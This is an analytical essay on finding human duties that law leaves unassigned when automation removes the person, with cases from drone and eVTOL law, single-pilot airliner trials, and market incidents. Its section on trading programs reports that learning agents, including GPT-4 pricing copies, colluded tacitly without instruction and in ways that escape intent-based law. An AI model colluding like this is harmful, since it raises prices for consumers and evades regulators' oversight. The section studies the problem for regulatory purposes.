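The Commission declined to set a maximum number. Unmanned Airspace's *UK Law Commission publishes recommendations on law changes to drone/eVTOL autonomous operations* quotes its reasons from the full report. More respondents wanted a limit than did not, but most of those who wanted one did not ask for a fixed number. The Commission also thought any fixed number would be arbitrary at such an early stage. Instead, the CAA would decide case by case.

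In 2024 the Commission pointed out that take-off and landing are the most demanding parts of a flight, and that VTOLs spend more of their time in them than other aircraft do. Operators might therefore have to stagger flights, and hand an aircraft to another pilot if two needed urgent attention at once. This is a sensible way to work out how many aircraft a person can control, but it could overestimate how many cabins that person can watch, since a passenger may fall ill during the quiet part of a flight.

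The regulations also do not specify whether an aircraft may switch between remote piloting and autonomous flight. They define an autonomous operation as a whole, without dividing it into phases. The Commission did not recommend a general change, because the industry had barely discussed the idea and the human factors were outside the Commission's expertise. It recommended only that, if the government permits switching, the rules set the conditions and identify who is legally responsible before, during and after the switch.

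The word "during" matters because a remote pilot may not notice the aircraft's request for help. The 2024 paper suggests that the aircraft should give the pilot a clear and timely request to take over, and should be able to continue safely if the pilot does not respond.

### Reporting what nobody saw

Pilots must report significant damage from a bird strike and any manoeuvre they make in response to a collision-avoidance warning. They must also tell air traffic services about potential bird hazards as soon as their workload allows. The Commission recommends that remote pilots have the same obligations, and that remotely piloted VTOLs be able to detect and record information about accidents and near accidents.

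A pilot on board can hear a bird hit the aircraft, but a remote pilot can report the strike only if the aircraft detects it. The Commission acknowledged in 2024 that the aircraft would need to raise an alert. VTOLs may also hit more birds than existing aircraft do, because they may fly lower and more quietly.

The duty to report bird hazards is more likely to be missed. A pilot who sees geese gathering beside a landing site has to warn someone even if no bird comes near the aircraft. Equipment built only to record accidents and near accidents would not record the geese. The remote pilot would have a duty to report the birds but might have no means of seeing them. A coverage table would reveal this problem if it had separate rows for seeing the birds and sending the report, instead of a single row for "report bird hazards" that would look complete.

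### Who takes over when there is no pilot

An autonomous flight, as the Commission uses the term, has no remote pilot who can intervene. The Commission considered three possible holders for the pilot's duties on such flights:

| Possible duty-holder | Advantage | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | One organisation answers for the whole flight and can delegate tasks to staff or equipment | No particular person has to do the task unless the operator assigns it |
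| Cabin or ground crew | They are close to the passengers and baggage | A service may have no crew |
| Flight supervisor | Authorities have a person to contact, who can also answer for checks and safety briefings | The supervisor cannot change the aircraft's course, and international aviation law expects a pilot |

The flight supervisor would be a new legal role. The supervisor might check that everyone is seated before take-off, tell a passenger to stop interfering with a door, and report a bird strike. The Commission thought it clearly inappropriate to hold the supervisor responsible for operating the aircraft safely, but was less sure whether the supervisor could realistically be responsible for the people on board.

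It preferred to move most of the pilot's duties to the operator, which could still employ a supervisor to carry them out. But it made no formal recommendation for passenger flights, because nobody yet knows which safety duties an autonomous flight will require. The preference seems right, since every flight will have an operator and may have no crew. However, someone filling in a coverage table could then write "operator" in every duty-holder cell without finding out who or what will do the work, so the table needs a separate column for that.

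The Commission was also cautious about help for disabled passengers. Airlines must currently provide certain assistance, such as helping a passenger reach the toilet. Without cabin crew, much of this help would have to come from the design of the aircraft. In 2024 the Commission asked whether design standards and operators' licences should include accessibility. In its final report it relied instead on the CAA's existing equality duty as a public body, which it said should encourage accessible design. Specific tasks that crew members perform would then depend on the regulator's general duty.

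The Commission also left some issues for later. In its view, it was too early to change how regulators certify the most advanced AI, because it expected none to be approved for at least a decade. It recommended a forum on the rules of the air, many of which rely on a pilot's judgement or voice. The government was due to give an interim response to the report within six months of publication and a full one within a year.

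### Duties that become design requirements

Some autonomous drones already fall under British regulations. For medium-risk flights, the operator has to allocate duties that would otherwise belong to the remote pilot, such as avoiding collisions. The Commission thought it would be difficult to give these to any person when nobody could intervene. Its recommendation 25 turns them into requirements for the machine. The operator would have to use an aircraft that can:

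- keep to the limits and conditions of its authorisation;
- avoid crewed aircraft, and stop a flight that may endanger other aircraft, people, animals, property or the environment;
- obey the limits in restricted areas;
- follow the operator's procedures;
- stay away from an emergency response unless the emergency services give permission.

This has an advantage over naming a person who could do nothing in flight. A regulator can test a machine before anyone uses it, and the result does not depend on whether an employee was alert.

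Somebody has to turn each duty into something a machine can do. A person flying a drone over a field can turn back if horses start to bolt, but the designer of an autonomous drone has to decide beforehand which animals it should recognise, what counts as distress and how far away it should stay. To stay clear of a rescue, the drone would need either a signal from the emergency services or a way to recognise what is happening below it.

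Cook and colleagues noted in their ASTM white paper that automation moves operational decisions from the operator to the manufacturer. A pilot decides whether to turn back as the wind rises, but with an autonomous aircraft an engineer may have made that decision years earlier by setting a wind limit. Recommendation 25 still leaves the legal duty with the operator, who may be unable to check how the manufacturer made such choices.

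An injured person might be able to claim against the manufacturer under product liability law, which covers harm from defective products. The Law Commission concluded that this law needed a wider review in light of AI and left that review to a separate project. According to the Commission's *Product liability*, that project's consultation is open until 14 January 2027. For now, the operator may have to answer for a decision the manufacturer made.

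Recommendation 25 also fixes the contents of the list more firmly. A remote pilot can respond to something that is not on a list of duties, but a drone built to meet only the listed requirements may not.

### The driver's other duties

Drivers have legal duties besides driving. In Great Britain, a driver must make sure that children under 14 wear seat belts. After a crash that injures someone else, the driver must stop and give a name and address to anyone with good reason to ask. It is also an offence to use a vehicle with a dangerous load.

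The Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission dealt with such duties in a joint review of automated vehicles, completed in January 2022. The first of their three consultations drew 178 responses totalling more than 2,600 pages, according to PoliticsHome's *Law Commissions analysis of responses to automated vehicle consultation*.

The Commissions split the driver's role in two. While an authorised car drives itself, the person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge". That person is not liable for how the car drives, for example if it speeds, but keeps the driver's other duties, including insuring the car, securing loads and making sure children wear seat belts. If a journey does not need a user-in-charge, a licensed operator oversees it. Parliament adopted this scheme in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. In June 2025 the government said it expected to implement the Act fully in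 the second half of 2027, with pilot services from spring 2026. There is therefore still little evidence of how the division works in practice.

Keeping the remaining duties with the person in the driving seat is a good way to avoid leaving them with nobody. An adult who no longer has to steer can still look round and tell a child to put a belt on. The same person may also do things that no rule requires, such as noticing that the child is about to be sick.

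The division is harder to maintain in a taxi with no driver. An operator could use sensors to check the seat belts and refuse to start the journey until everyone was wearing one, but it could not fasten the belt of a four-year-old whose arthritic grandmother cannot manage the buckle. The seat belt rule requires that passengers be belted, and the driver's help was one way of achieving that.

The duty to stop after a crash leaves out even more. The Road Traffic Act 1988 requires the driver to stop and exchange details, but not to help the injured. An operator could comply with the requirement to exchange details by transmitting its name, address and registration number within seconds. A driver who has stopped can also call an ambulance, wave down approaching traffic or press a coat against a wound. The Highway Code advises people at a crash to call the emergency services, and many drivers would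 do so anyway. Lawyers who transferred only the duty to exchange details would leave first aid off the list.

### What consultation added

Public consultation gives people who know the work a chance to name duties that the lawyers overlooked. The aviation review provides only modest evidence that respondents did so. The impact assessment in the Law Commission's *Aviation Autonomy* (2026) records 53 responses to the first consultation, 23 to the second and more than 150 meetings. Respondents included drone companies, general aviation groups, trade associations, air traffic service providers, legal experts and regulators. The assessment's list does not include passenger groups or cabin crew, but it may be incomplete.

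The second consultation was about traffic management for drones. The Law Commission's *Aviation autonomy* (2026) contains replies from 16 organisations, five named individuals and two anonymous respondents. The organisations included insurers, the Met Office and a professional body for air traffic controllers. One member of the public wrote that there was "no real point to this process", and the British Gliding Association replied that most of the subject was beyond its expertise.

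The most useful addition came from the CAA, which answered two open questions by asking the Commission to consider how the law should place a duty of care on companies that manage drone traffic. Air traffic controllers and their employers already have one. The Commission had asked about certification, offences and liability, but the CAA was familiar with controllers' work and noticed that this duty should carry over too. A duty of care is a general standard, though, so an engineer would still have to ask controllers what they do to fulfil it.

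The CAA also raised "just culture", the practice of encouraging people to report mistakes by not punishing honest ones. It said this would need thought as automation increases, because people will still be involved in aviation but in different roles.

D-RisQ, another respondent, argued that the power supply to ground equipment will fail sooner or later. A captain on board can still act when that happens. D-RisQ concluded that an autonomous aircraft must be able to keep itself safe without help from the ground.

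The first consultation was closer to the work of pilots. Comparing its proposals with the final recommendations gives a rough idea of what changed. The duty to check seat belts now covers taxiing and any other time safety requires it, as well as take-off and landing. Responsibility for drunk passengers moved to the remote pilot. The summary does not attribute either change to a particular response. Nearly every subject in the recommendations on VTOLs was already in the 2024 paper.

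The lawyers may have made a thorough list, or their questions may have limited what respondents added to it. Of the 26 questions in the chapter on VTOLs, 15 were proposals followed by "Do you agree?" Only three invited respondents to name additional responsibilities or other problems with the law. A better test would be to ask pilots and cabin crew to write their own lists before seeing the Commission's. Comparing the lists would show which duties the lawyers had missed and how many respondents were needed to find them.

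### Work that no statute names

The pilot's broadest duty, responsibility for the safety of everyone on board, is also the one most likely to hide a gap. It covers almost anything a pilot does to protect passengers, so if the law transfers it to the operator, the table has no empty cells, even if much of the work has stopped.

Suppose the pilot of a small aircraft greets passengers at the door and sees that one is grey and sweating. The pilot might ask whether the passenger feels well enough to fly. An operator working from the specific duties would train its ground staff to look for people who are drunk, on drugs or dangerous, and they might miss the sick passenger. A pilot might also help in ways that have nothing to do with flight safety, such as waiting at a remote site after dark until the last passenger's lift arrives. A lawyer listing the pilot's duties under aviation law would have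 no reason to include this.

A list of legal duties is also weak on emergencies. The Commission recommends that operators of remotely piloted VTOLs have procedures for any "reasonably foreseeable" emergency. Unmanned Airspace reports that the Commission decided against extending this to emergencies that nobody could foresee. That is reasonable, because operators cannot write procedures for emergencies they have not imagined.

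On a crewed flight, the law relies on the pilot to handle unforeseen events. The pilot must take any action they consider necessary for safety, even if it breaks local rules. A remote pilot with the commander's responsibilities could still make that judgement, though with less information. On an autonomous flight, the operator would have procedures for foreseeable emergencies and perhaps a general responsibility for safety. If something happened that the procedures did not cover, nobody could change the aircraft's course.

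## Experiments that take the person out

An experiment can reveal duties that nobody thought to list. Researchers run the same task with and without a person and look for anything that gets worse. If a crew makes more mistakes when one member is away, that member was probably doing something useful.

The comparison is clearest when the same people do the task both ways, half starting with the full crew and half with the reduced one. Scores may show a decline but not its cause, so researchers also film the work and question people afterwards.

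### One pilot in the cruise

European rules require two pilots on jet airliners. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed that on long flights one pilot could sleep during the cruise while the other flies alone with extra automation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned Dutch and German aerospace centres to find out whether this could be as safe as flying with two pilots. The project ended in June 2025. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Zon and Roelen, 2025) brings together its two simulator experiments, a large survey of pilots and several reviews of earlier research.

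*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes the larger experiment. In September 2024, nine two-person crews each flew two scenarios in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. The co-pilot flew alone while the captain waited elsewhere in the building. The co-pilot could press a button to call the captain back. The captain returned within a few minutes but was not supposed to touch anything or join in decisions until 15 minutes after the call. This delay imitated *sleep inertia*, the grogginess that people feel after waking.

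In the first scenario, a passenger fell ill on a flight from Frankfurt to Buenos Aires. The cabin crew called the cockpit four times in 35 minutes to report that the passenger was dizzy, then unconscious, then stable, and finally having a heart attack. Meanwhile Lisbon, the obvious place to land, closed because of high winds. In the second scenario, one of the aircraft's two hydraulic systems overheated over the North Atlantic, and the other failed just as the captain sat down again.

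The pilots rated their mental workload from 0 to 10. They also answered ten questions about how well they understood the situation, which the researchers combined into a score with a maximum of 70. These are the typical ratings from the co-pilots:

| Rating | Before the captain resumed duty | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Mental workload, sick passenger | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Mental workload, hydraulic failure | 7.9 | 6.8 |
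| Understanding, sick passenger | 39.0 | 44.7 |
| Understanding, hydraulic failure | 32.8 | 37.4 |

The co-pilots felt they understood more once the captain was back, but the differences were small and individual ratings varied widely. During the hydraulic failure, two co-pilots rated their workload while alone at 10 and two at 0.

The experiment also had no flights with two pilots on duty throughout. Niedermeier and Buch compared an earlier part of each flight with a later part, when different things were happening. Workload in the first scenario may have risen after the captain's return simply because the passenger had become more ill. More than half of the captains started helping before their 15 minutes were up, so the ratings probably understate how hard it would be to manage alone.

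The videos are more informative. One co-pilot decided to divert to Lisbon without noticing that the airport had closed. He discovered the mistake only when he explained to the captain what had happened and why he had chosen Lisbon, and the crew went to Faro instead. Having to explain the decision was enough to expose the mistake, even though the captain had not caught it and had also asked for directions to Lisbon at first. A list of the second pilot's functions might include checking the choice of airport but could easily omit listening to the other pilot explain a decision.

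In eight of the 18 flights, the co-pilot chose a new destination before the captain was back on duty, and in four of these the crew later changed it. Two of those changes may not have corrected mistakes, because each sent an aircraft with failed hydraulics to London, about an hour further away, although its display showed an instruction to land as soon as possible. Those crews had calculated the landing distance without counting on reverse thrust, which still worked, so only London's runway seemed long enough. Niedermeier and Buch could not establish whether the crews had left out reverse thrust deliberately. The second pilot clearly influenced decisions, but this experiment cannot show how often this improved them.

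The co-pilots also had to decide when to call for help. Four called the captain after the first or second message about the passenger, and five waited until the heart attack. Some said they did not want to disturb the captain's rest without a good reason, especially as the captain was their superior. In an ordinary cockpit, a pilot can easily mention a small worry to the person in the next seat. When that person is asleep, the pilot has to decide whether the worry is serious enough to wake them, and may decide too late.

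### When the other pilot is really asleep

In the second experiment, the resting pilots slept, unlike the captains in Munich, who had spent their break awake, some of them in a coffee bar. *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6* (Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier, 2025) describes tests of five crews in an Airbus A320 simulator in Braunschweig. The pilots arrived at three in the morning after about three and a half hours' sleep. The captain flew alone while the first officer slept in the next seat, wearing electrodes that recorded brain activity.

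Two crews completed the planned two and a half hours. For the other three, the researchers closed the destination airport after 67 minutes, so that the captain had to wake the first officer. Three minutes later, they started an engine fire. The two uninterrupted crews had the same fire about an hour after their first officers woke.

The interrupted crews, in which a pilot was woken for the emergency, were almost as quick. On average, they released the first fire extinguisher 1.2 minutes after the warning, compared with 1.0 minute for the others. But these times don't reflect a problem in one of the three interrupted crews. The first officer felt unfit to act, so the captain did both pilots' jobs and checked his own actions as best he could. The crew still dealt with the fire, but without the independent check a second pilot provides.

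Four of the five captains reported high levels of fatigue while flying alone, and several thought they had briefly fallen asleep. To avoid waking the first officer, the captains moved around less and contacted the cabin and air traffic control less often than they would have liked, although both are ways to stay awake. A sleeping colleague may therefore be worse for the flying pilot's alertness than an empty seat.

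Fischer and colleagues planned for ten crews to fly both versions, but in ten months they found only five willing to take part, so each crew flew only one. They also had no crews flying normally with two pilots, so they could not tell how much of the captains' fatigue came from being alone and how much from getting up in the middle of the night.

Some pilots mentioned that less experienced pilots learn by talking to more experienced ones during quiet hours in the cruise, and that this learning would be lost if one of them were always asleep. Measurements of a single flight could not detect the loss, because its effects might appear only years later, when the junior pilot becomes a captain.

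### Noticing that a pilot is ill

The second pilot can also notice if the first becomes incapacitated, though neither experiment tested this. Zon and Roelen cite a 1971 simulator study in which one pilot secretly faked subtle incapacitation. The other took a minute and a half on average to notice, and sometimes four minutes. Zon and Roelen set this as the standard for a machine to meet, and found no single instrument that can detect every kind of incapacitation. A co-pilot can notice closing eyes, sweat, a change in skin colour or an illogical command, and ask the other pilot how they feel. Cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes, but they might miss subtle signs, and many cargo flights have no cabin crew.

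Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, describe a survey in which European pilots had noticed subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice in every 1,000 flight hours. This is a rough estimate, because the survey did not define the term and the answers probably include ordinary tiredness. It also leaves out cases the respondents did not notice.

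They also report a natural experiment in American accident data from the 1980s. Charter and similar flights had 32 cases of incapacitation and 32 deaths, all on flights with one pilot. Scheduled airlines had 51 cases, and in each the other pilot landed the aircraft safely. But the flights differed in more than the number of pilots, since charter aircraft are often smaller and less automated. Accident records may also omit lone pilots who felt faint and recovered.

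Medical standards for pilots also depend on this protection. A doctor who passes a pilot with a small risk of heart trouble is relying on a colleague in the next seat. Simons, Maher and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aeromedical Concerns About Extended Minimum Crew Operations* that flying with one pilot in the cruise would need a new way of assessing medical risk, because doctors currently treat the second pilot as one of the main safeguards. Simons worked on the EASA project as a subcontractor.

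### What experts had already predicted

Many of the hazards the project reported came from sources other than experiments. Before any crew entered a simulator, *Report on Baseline Risk Framework for eMCOs* (Roelen, 2023) drew 26 scenarios from scientific literature, aircraft manuals and information from pilots, and grouped them under four functions from an older NASA list. The project also held three workshops. *Final report on stakeholder engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025) lists the groups the project consulted, including pilots, airlines, air traffic controllers, regulators and the manufacturers Airbus, Dassault and Embraer.

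The table separates what happened in the simulators from what came from experts, surveys or earlier research:

| Hazard | Evidence from the two experiments | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks a decision | A co-pilot chose a closed airport | Analysts predicted it beforehand |
| The flying pilot becomes drowsy | Four of five captains reported high fatigue | Pilots described it in the survey |
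| The woken pilot is groggy | One of three felt unfit to act | Earlier studies found effects lasting up to 35 minutes |
| The flying pilot hesitates to wake the other | Five of nine waited for the heart attack | Pilots raised related worries in workshops |
| Nobody notices that the flying pilot is ill | Not tested | The 1971 study, the survey and accident data |
| The cabin loses pressure while a pilot sleeps | Not tested | Analysts doubt that a sleeper could put on a mask within 15 seconds |
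| The flying pilot needs the toilet | Pilots raised it afterwards | A separate review of physical needs |

The experts had predicted most of the major problems, and they could consider dangers that would be difficult to stage realistically, such as a sudden loss of cabin pressure. The experiments added details of how people behave. One captain in Braunschweig slowed down after the airport closed to give the first officer time to wake up, and later wondered whether this was safe. In Munich, a co-pilot with failed hydraulics kept flying towards Iceland, away from airports in Britain, until the captain could take part in the decision. An expert who assumed that the lone pilot would do the work of two could easily miss these delays.

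Zon and Roelen concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate that flying with one pilot during cruise is as safe as flying with two. This conclusion is weaker than a finding that flying with one pilot is more dangerous. Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the equipment meant to replace the second pilot, and both experiments used existing cockpits.

EASA accepted the conclusion and decided to develop "smart cockpit" technology for flights with two pilots first. This is a good way to continue the experiment because airlines can compare a drowsiness alarm with what the second pilot notices, including anything the alarm wasn't designed to detect. The second pilot can also still act if the alarm fails.

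### From a clue to an empty cell

An experiment can show that a function matters, but finding out whether a rule covers it still requires reading the rules. Airline pilots already train to watch each other for signs of incapacitation, so this is not an unwritten duty in today's cockpit. The briefing that exposed the Lisbon mistake is a better candidate for a duty that no rule covers. Some long flights carry extra pilots who take turns resting. Zon and Roelen report that EASA's operating rules contain no requirement or guidance on how these pilots should brief each other when they change places. Pilots may also nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes, and the guidance on these naps calls for a briefing but doesn't specify what it should cover.

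In a coverage table, the duty "explain your decision to someone who can question it" would therefore have an empty rule cell, or at most vague guidance. Two pilots on a normal flight do this all the time without calling it a briefing. If one of them is asleep, a regulator would have to require it at particular moments, and a machine that replaced the second pilot would need some equivalent.

Experiments are also poor at predicting rare events. Suppose a lone pilot would make a fatal mistake in one of every 100 emergencies. Nine crews facing one emergency each would have about a 9% chance of making even one such mistake. If all nine coped, the true failure rate could still be as high as 28%, at the usual 95% confidence limit. No affordable number of simulator flights could confirm that a lone pilot meets a limit like the 10⁻⁷ in Cook and colleagues' example.

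Pilots may also behave differently in a real emergency. Fischer and colleagues point out that fear could sharpen a sleepy pilot's attention or overwhelm it. Waking the captain is also easier in a simulator, because the pilot won't have to explain to an airline why a flight to Buenos Aires landed in Portugal.

### Trading programs that learn to hold back

In finance, researchers can remove people and let programs do the trading. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji did this with a standard economic model of a market in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025). A few speculators have information about what an asset is worth. Other investors buy and sell for unrelated reasons, which adds noise to the price. If a speculator trades heavily, the price moves towards the asset's true value and every speculator's profit shrinks. The speculators would earn most as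 a group if they all traded cautiously, but each could gain in the short run by trading more.

The researchers gave each speculator's role to a simple learning program. It keeps an estimate of how profitable each action is in each situation, and updates the estimate after every trade:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + ρ × best estimate for the next situation)

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and ρ sets how much weight it gives future profit. The programs could not send each other messages, and nobody told them to cooperate. They still learned to compete less, and earned more than they would have by competing fully.

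Dou, Goldstein and Ji found two ways that trading programs can come to collude. When there is little noise, the programs can tell from the price whether one of them has traded too heavily. They learn to trade cautiously as long as the price looks normal and aggressively for a while when it does not, which makes it unprofitable to deviate. When there is a lot of noise, the programs cannot detect heavy trading and collude through bad learning instead. An aggressive trade sometimes loses a lot of money through bad luck. The program then lowers its estimate of that action's value and stops trying it, so it never learns that the action was profitable on average. If all the programs make the same mistake, they all trade too cautiously.

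An earlier experiment with shops in place of traders gives a sense of the size of the effect. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues let similar programs set prices, and measured the result on this scale:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A score of 0 means full competition, and 1 means the sellers earn as much as a monopoly would. With two programs, the score was about 0.85 in the main version. It was 0.64 with three programs and 0.56 with four. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually raised prices again, which looks like a cartel punishing a member for undercutting the others and then resuming cooperation.

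These markets are much simpler than real ones, with few competitors, no newcomers, and conditions that hardly change while the programs practise for hundreds of thousands of rounds. A real company would lose a lot of money while its program learned. The long training is less of a problem for language models, which start with a great deal of knowledge about business. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish and colleagues asked copies of GPT-4 to set prices for competing firms. Within a few hundred rounds, the models were charging more than competitive prices, although nobody had told them to collude. Small changes to the wording of their instructions changed the prices a lot. The experiment again simulated shops, and it used a model that is now old, so it is only indirect evidence about today's trading agents.

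Another weakness, which matters more for finding implicit duties, is that all three teams compared their programs with a calculated competitive market, not with people doing the same job. People also collude without talking. When Steffen Huck and colleagues had volunteers play rival firms in *Two Are Few and Four Are Many* (2004), pairs sometimes colluded but groups of four or more did not. Calvano's programs still collected over half of the possible extra profit in groups of four. This suggests that people in larger markets were providing some competition that programs might not, but the two experiments used different markets. A proper test would put people and programs in the same market.

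### Laws that look for an agreement or an intention

American competition law forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Courts have long allowed firms to watch their rivals and match their prices, as long as they do not agree to do so. This worked reasonably well because people who want to collude usually have to talk, which leaves emails, chat messages and witnesses. Anyone they invite can also refuse or report them. When programs learn separately to hold back from competing, nobody receives an invitation that they could refuse or report.

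Some rules on market manipulation depend on what a trader intends. For example, American law on futures trading forbids *spoofing*, placing an order while intending to cancel it before anyone can accept it. A prosecutor can look for a human trader's intention in messages or testimony. If a program learns by trial and error that placing and cancelling orders is profitable, its developer may have intended only for it to make money.

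These rules still apply to people, and to companies that use programs to carry out a human plan. In Bennett Moses's scheme they have become too narrow, because they forbid one way of causing the harm and programs may now cause it in another. A text audit could easily miss this, because a trading program can obey both rules. An auditor would have to ask how people used to cause the harm and whether a machine needs to do it the same way.

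Existing law may cover more than this suggests. The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation defines manipulation partly by its effects, such as holding a price at an artificial level, so a regulator does not always have to prove intent. A company that discovers its program is colluding and keeps using it would also find it harder to plead ignorance. Where competitors use the same supplier, investigators can look for an agreement in the usual way. The US Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024, alleging that landlords shared confidential data through its rent-setting software.

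These arguments are strongest when there is a shared supplier, shared data or a manager who knew, and much weaker for the speculators in Dou, Goldstein and Ji's market, which have none of these. It is also doubtful whether trading less than they could counts as holding a price at an artificial level, since no law requires a speculator to trade.

In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018), the economist Joseph Harrington proposed prohibiting certain pricing strategies themselves, whether or not anyone agreed to them. Investigators can test a program by feeding it a rival's price cut and seeing whether it retaliates, whereas they can't rerun a human manager's decisions. This test would probably catch programs like Calvano's. It might not catch traders that collude through bad learning, because they have no punishment strategy to find. To detect those,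 an investigator would have to compare their trades with what competing traders would have done, which would require knowing a great deal about the market.

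## Incident records from systems in use

Systems in use encounter situations that no experimenter thought to stage, and police officers, regulators, companies and reporters record some of them. *Incident mining* means coding reports of accidents, near misses and successful rescues to find duties that no rule assigned.

### Coding an incident

The coder asks four questions about each report:

1. What happened, and which task did nobody carry out?
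2. What would a competent person in the role have done?
3. Did a rule in force that day require it?
4. Who held the duty once the person had gone?

The answers put each neglected task into one of four groups:

| Code | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Breach | A rule required the task of someone identifiable, who could have done it and did not |
| Conflict | The machine could not obey a rule, or a rule forbade its use, because the rule assumes a person |
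| Unclear rule | A rule may have applied, but its meaning or its duty-holder is in doubt |
| Void | No rule required the task of anyone |

Coding each task separately is better than coding the whole incident, because one incident can include a breach of a rule, an unclear rule and a task that no rule covers. If only a general standard applied to a task, the coder should note that beside the code, along with whether any court or regulator had already applied the standard to that kind of task.

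The second question is the easiest to get wrong, because the coder knows the outcome. In a 1975 experiment by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, people who were told how an obscure historical conflict ended judged that outcome to have been more likely than others did. Similarly, a coder who knows that a firm lost hundreds of millions of dollars will find it obvious that somebody should have read an email. One remedy is to show an experienced worker the report only up to the critical moment and ask what they would do next.

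Two people should also code the same reports separately. Researchers usually measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

For rare codes such as voids, the plain percentage of agreement overstates how reliable the coding is. If two coders each find ten voids in 100 reports, but only five of them are the same, they agree on 90 reports. Chance alone would produce agreement on 82, so κ is 0.08 ÷ 0.18, or about 0.44.

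### The flash crash of May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The fall briefly erased $862 billion, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC bans stub quotes blamed for flash-crash losses* (2010). That September, the staffs of two market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published their final findings, available through CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

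According to the findings, an investment firm wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. When other programs began rapidly trading the contracts with one another, volume rose and the firm's program sold faster. It finished in about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of similar size, the firm had traded partly by hand and partly with programs that took price and time into account, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

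Few incident reports include such a useful comparison. The people who handled the earlier sale didn't have to go slowly, but they did, probably because they wanted a good price. The task "slow down when the market cannot absorb what you are selling" is therefore a possible void. The comparison is imperfect because traders were already nervous on 6 May.

The trouble then spread to individual shares. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports official figures showing that about two billion shares changed hands between 2.40 and 3 pm, more than 98% of them within 10% of their earlier prices. But in some shares and funds the buyers disappeared, and trades went through at a penny or at $100,000. These absurd prices came from *stub quotes*. Market makers, the firms that continuously offer to buy and sell a share, were obliged to quote a price for both buying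 and selling. A firm that did not want to trade could meet this obligation by offering to buy at one cent, a price it never expected anyone to accept.

Two tasks that people used to do were no longer being done here. A broker with an order to sell shares in the consulting firm Accenture, which had been trading at around $40, would have telephoned the customer before selling at a penny a share. The other task belonged to the *specialists*, who for decades worked on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange, each responsible for particular shares. A specialist had to help keep the market "fair and orderly", which could mean buying with their own firm's money when everyone else was selling.

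When the exchange replaced its specialists with "designated market makers" in 2008, it gave them a version of that duty. But the exchange's share of the volume in its own listed shares fell from about 79% in January 2005 to about 25% in October 2009, according to SEC figures. An audit of its rule book would have found the duty still there. On the electronic markets that had taken most of the business, market makers had to quote a price, but no rule required the price to be reasonable.

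At the time, WatersTechnology's *SEC-CFTC Find Flash-Crash Smoking Gun* called the absence of specialists as a last resort the most important lesson of the crash. Evidence from the October 1987 crash only partly supports this view, since the presidential commission found that some specialists had bought heavily in the falling market while others had sold into it. People with the duty would probably have prevented the one-cent trades but might not have prevented the fall.

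Regulators filled the gap with new rules. Within two weeks, the SEC's chair told Congress that the agency was working with the exchanges to limit how far a single share's price could move before trading paused. The ban on stub quotes took effect on 6 December 2010. WatersTechnology's *SEC Bans Stub Quotes* explains that quotes had to stay within set percentages of the best national price. The SEC's announcement set these at 8% for shares covered by the new trading pauses, 20% for the same shares near the opening and close, and 30% for other listed shares.

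A market maker could still satisfy the new rule by offering to buy 100 shares at 8% below the market. The ban closed the loophole in the quoting rule, but on most markets it left no one responsible for the specialists' harder task of buying when nobody else would.

In 2015 American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader based near London, with manipulating the same futures market that afternoon. The 2010 findings had not mentioned him. Coders should be ready to revise their records, because an incident that seems to show a missing duty may later turn out to involve a breach of an existing one.

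### Knight Capital: a breach that looks like a void

On 1 August 2012, a faulty software installation nearly ruined the broker Knight Capital in 45 minutes. A technician had installed new trading software on only seven of the firm's eight servers. When the market opened, the eighth ran old code and kept sending orders because it no longer detected that earlier ones had been filled. Courthouse News, quoting the SEC's order, reports that Knight ended up owning $3.5 billion of 80 stocks it had not wanted to buy and owing $3.15 billion of 74 others. Closing these positions cost more than $460 million.

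Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent a group of staff 97 automated emails that named the order router and an error. The SEC found that Knight did not act on them. The firm had not designed the messages as alerts, so nobody had the job of responding to them.

An existing rule covered this case, so it is not a void under the third question in the coding procedure. It resembles one because a floor trader who found himself buying billions of dollars of shares would have stopped, and no regulation required anyone to read that particular kind of email. But since 2010, the market access rule had required brokers to have controls reasonably designed to limit the risks of their access to the markets, including risks from automated systems. In its order of 16 October 2013, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, the SEC found that Knight had broken this rule, in part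 because it lacked adequate controls at the last point before orders left for the market. Knight paid a $12 million penalty.

Knight should therefore be coded as a breach, and it would be wrong to count it as a success in a search for missing rules. This was the first time the SEC had enforced the rule, and in its order it spelled out tasks that the general standard "reasonably designed" leaves to judgement. For example, Knight had no written procedure for a second technician to check that new software was on every server. An engineer building a trading system can use that detail, so the coder should record it even though the legal gap was closed before the accident.

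### Driverless cars and fire engines

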